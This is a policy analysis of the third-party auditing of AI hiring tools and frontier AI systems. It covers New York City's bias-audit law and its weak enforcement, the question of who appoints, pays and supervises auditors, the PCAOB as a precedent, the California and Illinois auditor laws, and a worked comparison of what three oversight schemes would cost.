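Even with complete data, an audit of a tool that scores applicants can be misleading. Auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top tenth. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. An employer should therefore ask the vendor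 for results at the cut-off it plans to use.

Readers could easily overestimate what these audits showed. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when information was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case in which it reported a failure. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

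### Why so few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job seeker would. The students searched in late 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After further checks and emails to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

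Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website doesn't use hiring software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it prevents anyone from calculating how many employers obey the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had employer clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

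An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for a continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for the other study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below that line. The auditors' impressions aren't measurements, but the contrast suggests that the published audits may be an unusually favourable sample.

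### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold advice on managing AI, and two of them found this more lucrative than the audits. Two interviewees worried that the fee itself might compromise independence. Others wanted to work more closely with clients, because a client that kept better records was easier to audit well.

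The interviewees also said that some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough. The final rules appear to forbid this because those auditors worked for the employer.

Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor may hold the records and refuse to release them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors. Others met clients who had never recorded applicants' sex or race and believed this meant their tools could not be biased. Some auditors inferred the missing information, although this is banned, and one client assumed that half its applicants were women.

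The rules left auditors many choices. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor or a standards body must decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out data from some periods if they disclose the omission. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the study doesn't show how often it happens.

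### The state's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, which rarely came. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. On one call, the helpline told the supposed victim to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

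DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving audit quality, the independence of auditors, their data and methods, and how employers posted results. One company could account for several of these, and a potential problem isn't a proven violation. Still, the difference suggests that the city's reviewers missed a good deal.

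All 32 companies in DCWP's review came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. The review therefore did not cover employers that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the problems the state had identified.

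In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers to prepare for more investigations and higher fines. Timko and Schmidt of DCI also expected firmer enforcement. Both firms sell services to employers worried about enforcement, and DCI produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. A better sign of change would be the number of cases that DCWP opens against employers that have published nothing. The Comptroller concluded that the department is allowed to investigate on its own initiative but rarely does, although Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no such power.

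### What became public because of the law

The law's defenders can point out that it makes public the kind of evidence that voluntary promises rarely produce. Anyone can look up how some named hiring tools treated applicants of different races, including unfavorable results. Employers also have to state how many applicants they left out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues needed those numbers to show how uncertain the ratios were.

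Some companies also changed their practices. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to document their AI systems and give more of their staff a say in how the company used them. Several vendors published audits although the law did not require them to. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed first attempt that had to come before better ones.

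None of this shows that hiring became fairer. An employer that drops a biased tool may go back to recruiters who are more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

### How much better auditors would have helped

If the city had chosen and paid every auditor but left the rest of the law unchanged, an employer that decided its tool wasn't covered would still not have needed an audit. Making auditors more independent can't correct that decision, because the employer makes it before any auditor is involved. More independent auditors could help with audits that employers withhold, but only if the auditors had to send their reports to the city.

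Better auditors would have produced many of the same misleading numbers. An honest auditor who follows the rules compares scores with the median, may pool data from other employers, and leaves out applicants of unknown sex. The city could fix these faults by changing its audit criteria, regardless of who pays for the audits.

Auditors' dependence on clients probably did some harm, since they had existing relationships to protect and considerable freedom to choose their data, but most of the evidence for this comes from interviews. Nobody has published back-checks that recalculate a sample of these audits from the original applicant records. The failures that outsiders can see therefore come mainly from employers deciding for themselves whether the law covers them, weak criteria and little enforcement, while false reporting by auditors would be much harder to see.

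Auditors may also have faced fairly little pressure because the law sets no pass mark. A client with a ratio of 0.75 may fear a lawsuit, but it can keep using its software. If the city banned tools that scored below 0.8 and still let employers choose their auditors, a small change in the data could keep a client's product legal. Ratios might then bunch just inside the limit, as Gujarat's pollution readings did.

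## Choosing who appoints, pays and supervises the assessor

New York City required audits of hiring software but let employers and vendors choose and pay the auditors. The next such law could change who appoints the auditor, who pays, what other business the auditor may do with the client, or who checks the work afterwards. Gujarat changed several of these at once and cut false passes by about 80%. Most current proposals change only one or two.

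### Who appoints the assessor

A regulator can keep a list of qualified assessors and draw one at random for each vendor. An assessor then can't win next year's work by being lenient, and the vendor can't shop around for a lenient assessor. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment after the experiment there. In AI, a regulator or another outsider could commission the assessment in place of the company being assessed. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points out that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, allows this.

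Random assignment works less well where assessors have very different skills. A draw could send a specialist in hiring bias to examine software meant to detect anger in callers' voices. The regulator can draw separately within each specialty, but for some frontier risks only two or three teams may be qualified, so drawing at random would change little. An assigned assessor also has less reason to be quick or thorough, because the vendor can't replace it and good work doesn't attract more clients. Gujarat dealt with this through back-checks and bonuses for accuracy. Firms on the list would also gain a steady supply of work and a reason to lobby against admitting newcomers.

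A regulator could compromise by drawing three names at random and letting the vendor pick one. This helps the vendor find the right expertise, but it also restores much of the vendor's ability to shop for a lenient assessor. If a third of the assessors on a long list are lenient, the chance of drawing at least one rises from 33% with one name to about 70% with three. A vendor with something to hide will probably know which assessor is lenient.

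### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the assessed company: insurers, a regulator-run pool, an industry levy, or business customers in high-stakes fields. They recommend none of them because so little evidence exists on how each would work. They ask for urgent research and wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, signed in September 2026, each company still hires its own auditor.

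In a pooled system, companies pay into a common fund that pays the assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one for frontier companies, with the first money coming from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic called for government or pooled funding in a June 2026 policy framework, described in *SB 813* (2026), a legislative staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

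With a pool, no single company can cut off an assessor's income. But if the Forum controlled the money, assessors would depend on all the large developers at once, and they could lose all their funding over a report that embarrassed the whole industry. A compulsory levy is safer, because companies have to keep paying after a report they dislike.

American listed companies already pay such a levy to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises their auditors. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, of which $280.3 million comes from listed companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The levy pays for supervision, and each company still pays for its own audit. The levy doesn't protect the PCAOB from politics, since the Securities and Exchange Commission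 (SEC) approves the budget and cut the levy by 18% for 2026.

Paying assessors from a pool also does little by itself if vendors still choose their assessors. A lenient assessor would attract more vendors and bill the pool. Whoever sets up the pool therefore also has to decide who appoints the assessors.

Insurers have a different reason to want accurate assessments. An insurer that covers employers against discrimination lawsuits can lose money when biased software passes. Brundage and colleagues think this makes insurers natural clients for auditors. But insurers lose money only when somebody makes a claim, and an applicant who never learns why the software rejected her won't make one. Policies also cap payouts. If the cap is $10 million, a disaster that does $1 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 million. Insurers can also protect themselves without an assessment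 by charging more or refusing to cover AI.

AIUC-1, a certification scheme from the AI Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. Before relying on such a scheme, an employer should ask who pays if a certified system causes harm. A certifier that bears much of the loss has good reason to be strict. If another insurer bears it, the certifier's incentives are closer to those of any firm that depends on fees. Two of the AI Underwriting Company's staff co-wrote Brundage's paper, which recommends that governments require frontier developers who sell to them to have explicit insurance for AI risks. That requirement would bring business to companies like the AI Underwriting Company.

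Customers could also pay the assessor. Auditors of clothing factories reported more violations when the brand paid than when the factory did. But every customer benefits from an assessment that any one of them buys, so each would rather let the others pay. If 100 employers use the same ranking software, they could split a $400,000 assessment for $4,000 each, but somebody would have to organise the collection.

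Customers don't always want an accurate audit either. An employer in New York City has to publish its impact ratios and could face a lawsuit over them, so it may want a flattering audit as much as the vendor does. Having customers pay the assessor should work best when a fault in the product would hurt the customer, as when a bank buys fraud-detection software.

### Rules for assessors whom clients still pay

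If vendors keep paying the assessor, a scheme can at least limit their other ties. Many schemes restrict assessors from consulting for the clients they assess, as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and ISO/IEC 17021-1 do, because consulting fees give an assessor more to lose by displeasing a client.

Firms can get around a ban on consulting for audit clients by moving the consulting to a sister company, or by auditing a client this year in the hope of advising it next year. A ban would also be hard on small AI assessors, some of whom earn more from advice than from audits. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of interviews with people who run assurance companies, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence called being a purely independent evaluator "nearly impossible" at present. Large firms with many other clients could more easily give up consulting for those they audit.

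Other professions also limit how much of a firm's annual fees can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Few auditors of frontier AI companies could meet either limit. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them all the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and ten to get down to 10%.

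Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI. A strict limit would favour the big accounting and consulting firms over specialists, who may know more about the models. It also wouldn't cover dependence on things other than fees, such as the free model access that METR used in its investigation of OpenAI's agents.

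Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an assessor and a company it assesses. Without them, an auditor who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it, and one who has just left the company may check her own work. Many experts also own shares in a developer they used to work for. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with shares in the audited company from leading the audit, and would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. This seems a sensible compromise while experts are scarce, provided the lead auditor understands the work well enough to question it.

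Earlier versions of California's bill on AI auditors required a 12-month gap between auditing a company and working for it, in either order. The final law forbids auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the vendor right after finishing a favourable report. The law separately bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but it is hard to prove that an auditor hoped for a job.

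Assessors have begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, METR, RAND, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends a standard called AEF-1 for evaluations of frontier AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the client. It also supports evaluators' freedom to choose their methods and measures of success.

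Fixed payment is necessary but weak protection, because a client may still not rehire an assessor after an unfavorable report. Disclosure lets readers take this into account, though they may not know how much it matters. AEF-1 is also self-regulation by assessors, and its founding members would benefit if developers came to expect it. The standard could still help assessors negotiate, since one can more easily refuse a developer's restrictive terms if its competitors refuse them too. But a developer can still hire an assessor that hasn't adopted the standard.

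### Raising the cost of a false pass

Back-checks are the best-tested way to make assessors careful while leaving most of the work to them. The vendor has to keep the version and data that the assessor examined, and the assessor has to record its methods well enough for somebody else to repeat them. Brundage and colleagues want such records for every frontier audit. A scheme should choose some back-checks at random, so that any assessor might be checked, and aim others at suspicious results, such as a cluster of scores just above the pass mark. The back-checkers must not depend on the assessors for work, or they will have the same conflict of interest as assessors who depend on vendors.

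Courts could also make assessors pay for harm caused by systems they carelessly passed. Fathom reports that it is almost entirely unsettled how the evaluator, the developer and the company using an AI system share responsibility if the system passes an evaluation and then causes harm. This uncertainty may discourage good firms from entering the market. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he wanted specialist insurance for auditors. Such insurance would give victims a better chance of compensation, since a small auditor can't pay large damages itself. But it would also protect careless auditors from most of the cost of their mistakes unless insurers charged them more.

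Personal responsibility may be easier to arrange. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing that found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Requiring a signature adds almost no expense, and the person who signs has a career to protect even if the firm is worth little. Illinois legislators included a signature requirement in SB 315, a frontier AI bill they passed in May 2026. The governor signalled he would sign it.

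The law can also reward a company too much for being certified. Under the first version of California's SB 813, courts hearing lawsuits over injuries or property damage would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A certificate would have been valuable to developers even if it revealed little, and they would have had a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but does not have to treat it as decisive.

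Publishing assessments lets outsiders check them for mistakes, as researchers did with New York City's audits. Outsiders can't do this if clients decide what to publish, and some employers there paid for audits and then kept them private. Under the Illinois bill, large developers publish only a summary, but the state's attorney general can see the full report. A regulator could also have assessors register every assessment when they start it. A vendor that commissioned three tests and published one would then have to explain why it withheld the other two.

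### What the PCAOB did for financial audits

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked one another's work through peer review. After Enron's collapse, Congress replaced that system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits. They inspect firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the PCAOB must by law publish a report. Companies continue to choose and pay their auditors, so the change offers evidence on what supervision can achieve when clients still pay.

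Investors seem to have trusted company accounts more after the PCAOB began inspecting auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices reacted when companies announced unexpectedly good or bad profits. Prices should move more if investors believe the figures. After inspections began at the large audit firms, the reaction grew by almost 20% relative to the reaction for foreign companies on American exchanges whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected.

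Other reforms after Enron might have had the same effect, so Gipper and colleagues also looked at small audit firms, which the PCAOB first inspected at different times over three years. Investors' reactions grew there too as inspections spread. This makes the result more convincing, but it still shows only that investors trusted the audits more, and they could have been wrong to do so. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB.

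Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with those open to inspection. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate profits less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, so it is unlikely that the inspected auditors were simply better all along.

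DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied outside opinions on whether a company's controls work, the kind of work the White House accord calls for. After PCAOB inspectors criticised more of these audits, auditors gave more clients an adverse opinion and charged higher fees. The extra adverse opinions went to companies that deserved them, so auditors weren't just protecting themselves by failing everyone.

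These studies are good evidence that a supervisor can improve audits without changing who pays for them. But supervision didn't make the audits reliable. Two decades after the PCAOB began, its inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in the 2022 and 2023 inspection cycles. In the deficient audits, the firm had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct.

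The rate fell to 20% in the 2024 cycle and then to 8% in the 2025 cycle. If earlier trends had continued, it would have been between 14% and 17%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability that the latest fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year.

Auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have chosen easier audits or become more forgiving. The blog suggests that the supervisor may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut its staff and budget, and the House of Representatives had voted to abolish it. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but none explaining this larger one. The four firms' reports were also dated from May to July, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.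 The blog says this could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but that this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential.

Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026) reported that the new chair is a retired Ernst & Young partner. His background isn't evidence that he intervened, and a supervisor needs people who understand auditing. But a body that supervises AI auditors would also struggle to find experts with no ties to the industry, so it would need a rule that keeps people off cases involving their former employers.

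Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw auditors' accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The PCAOB's recent troubles suggest two safeguards for such a body. Inspectors from outside the supervisor should repeat a few of its inspections, and the supervisor should publish any finding that its board removes after an auditor objects, with the reason. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a falling failure rate reflects better audits or more lenient inspections.

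### Licensed verifiers in California and a new profession in Britain

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that will decide who may call themselves an AI auditor in the state. AB 1405 sets up a public register by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. An early version would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

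The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", which companies may hire but don't have to. Auditors who apply must show that they are competent and describe the tests they propose to use. The copy on a bill-tracking site, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these verifiers to charge the company they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

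California has kept the arrangement in which auditees pay their verifiers, but has added a state agency to supervise the verifiers. The agency can suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest or misleading reports, but the law doesn't require it to repeat any of a verifier's work, so it may have trouble detecting either. The final law also dropped an earlier draft's plan for a commission to write safety standards for AI systems, so the state may end up vouching for verifiers who each apply a different test. Even when the state has designated a verifier, a buyer should ask which test it used.

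Fathom sponsored SB 813 and wants a larger assurance industry. BABL AI's founder testified in favour of AB 1405, which could protect established auditing firms like his from less qualified competitors. Accountants won an exemption from some of its requirements because their own licensing board already regulates them. Technology trade associations opposed the July version of SB 813, before legislators removed the commission. The associations had earlier complained that AI auditors lacked standards and professional accountability, which the two laws are partly meant to supply.

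Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require an audit twice a year by a federally licensed verifier, with the results going to the government. Under both, the developer still picks the auditor. If such a law passed, developers would have to hire one of the licensed verifiers, so the government would need to check the verifiers' work more closely than California plans to.

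In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government chose to start by building a profession of individual assessors. It had considered certifying assessors' methods and accrediting their firms, but thought the market was too young for either. It worried that certifying a method would suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. The first step was a consortium that was to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics and lists of the skills assessors need and the information they require from clients. Certifying or registering professionals would come later. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

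Professionals who can lose the right to practise, such as doctors and lawyers, have a personal reason to resist pressure from a client. A voluntary code doesn't provide that reason, because an assessor who breaks it can carry on working. The roadmap also doesn't change who appoints or pays assessors. It may improve assessors' skills sooner than it does anything for their honesty. The professional bodies that help to design the scheme could also gain members and sell training.

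### What three schemes would cost

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 vendors, of whom 30 don't comply with the rules, the same share as in the earlier example. Every check costs $400,000. The regulator could let vendors declare their own compliance and send public inspectors to 20 of them at random, require all 100 to hire an auditor, or assign the auditors itself and have somebody repeat 20 of the audits. The table assumes the public inspectors make no mistakes.

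| Scheme | Total cost | Non-compliant vendors found | Cost per vendor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration, with 20 random public inspections | $8 million | 6 | $1.3 million |
| Vendors choose and pay auditors, who wrongly pass 80% of non-compliant systems | $40 million | 6 | $6.7 million |
| Regulator assigns auditors, who wrongly pass 20%, and 20 audits are back-checked | $48 million | 24 | $2 million |

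Audits that vendors buy cost five times as much as the inspections and find no more failures. Self-declaration with inspections costs the least per failure found, but it leaves 24 non-compliant products on sale. Assigned auditors leave only 6, and the back-checks would probably catch one of those. Assigned auditors find 18 more failures than the inspections for another $40 million, or about $2.2 million each. A regulator who thinks a biased hiring product does more than $2.2 million of harm should prefer assigned auditors.

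The inspectors could also check all 100 vendors for $40 million. Even if they missed 20% of the failures, they would find 24, as many as the assigned auditors would, and cost $8 million less. The argument for private auditors is therefore mostly that governments don't have enough skilled inspectors, or don't want taxpayers to pay them. A levy could replace the taxpayers' money, but it wouldn't fix a shortage of skilled inspectors.

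The comparison depends heavily on how lenient vendor-paid auditors are. If they wrongly passed two thirds of non-compliant systems, close to the rate at which auditors passed failing readings under Gujarat's old rules, they would find 10 failures at $4 million each. If they wrongly passed one third, they would find 20 at $2 million each, the same cost per failure as with assigned auditors. If they wrongly passed 20%, they would find 24, and assignment and back-checks would add $8 million for almost no benefit.

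Nobody has measured this rate for AI auditors, but a regulator could roughly estimate it before choosing a scheme by repeating 20 randomly chosen vendor-paid audits that ended in a pass. This would cost $8 million. It would find about five false passes if the auditors were as lenient as in the table, and one or two if they wrongly passed only 20%.

The table leaves out deterrence, which could matter more than the failures each scheme finds. The vendor in the earlier example would save $3 million by hiding its software's bias. With a 20% chance of inspection, the penalty must exceed $15 million to make hiding the bias unprofitable. With assigned auditors, who catch 80% of failures, a penalty above $3.75 million is enough. New York City's fines are too low to deter this vendor under either scheme.

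Vendor-paid auditors also catch 20% of failures on average, but they deter less than inspectors do. A vendor with something to hide can look for a more lenient auditor than average, but it cannot choose whether an inspector visits. If an auditor refuses to certify the software, the vendor may lose only the time it takes to fix it or find another auditor.

Successful deterrence makes a scheme look worse in a table like this one. If the threat of inspection persuaded half of the 30 non-compliant vendors to fix their products, inspectors would find only 3 failures for the same $8 million, although 15 more products would comply. A regulator should therefore judge a scheme by how many vendors still fail, which it can estimate from random inspections but not from audits by lenient assessors. Twenty inspections give only a rough estimate, since with 6 failures in 20 the true rate could be anywhere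 from about 15% to 50%. Repeating the inspections each year would show more clearly whether vendors were improving.
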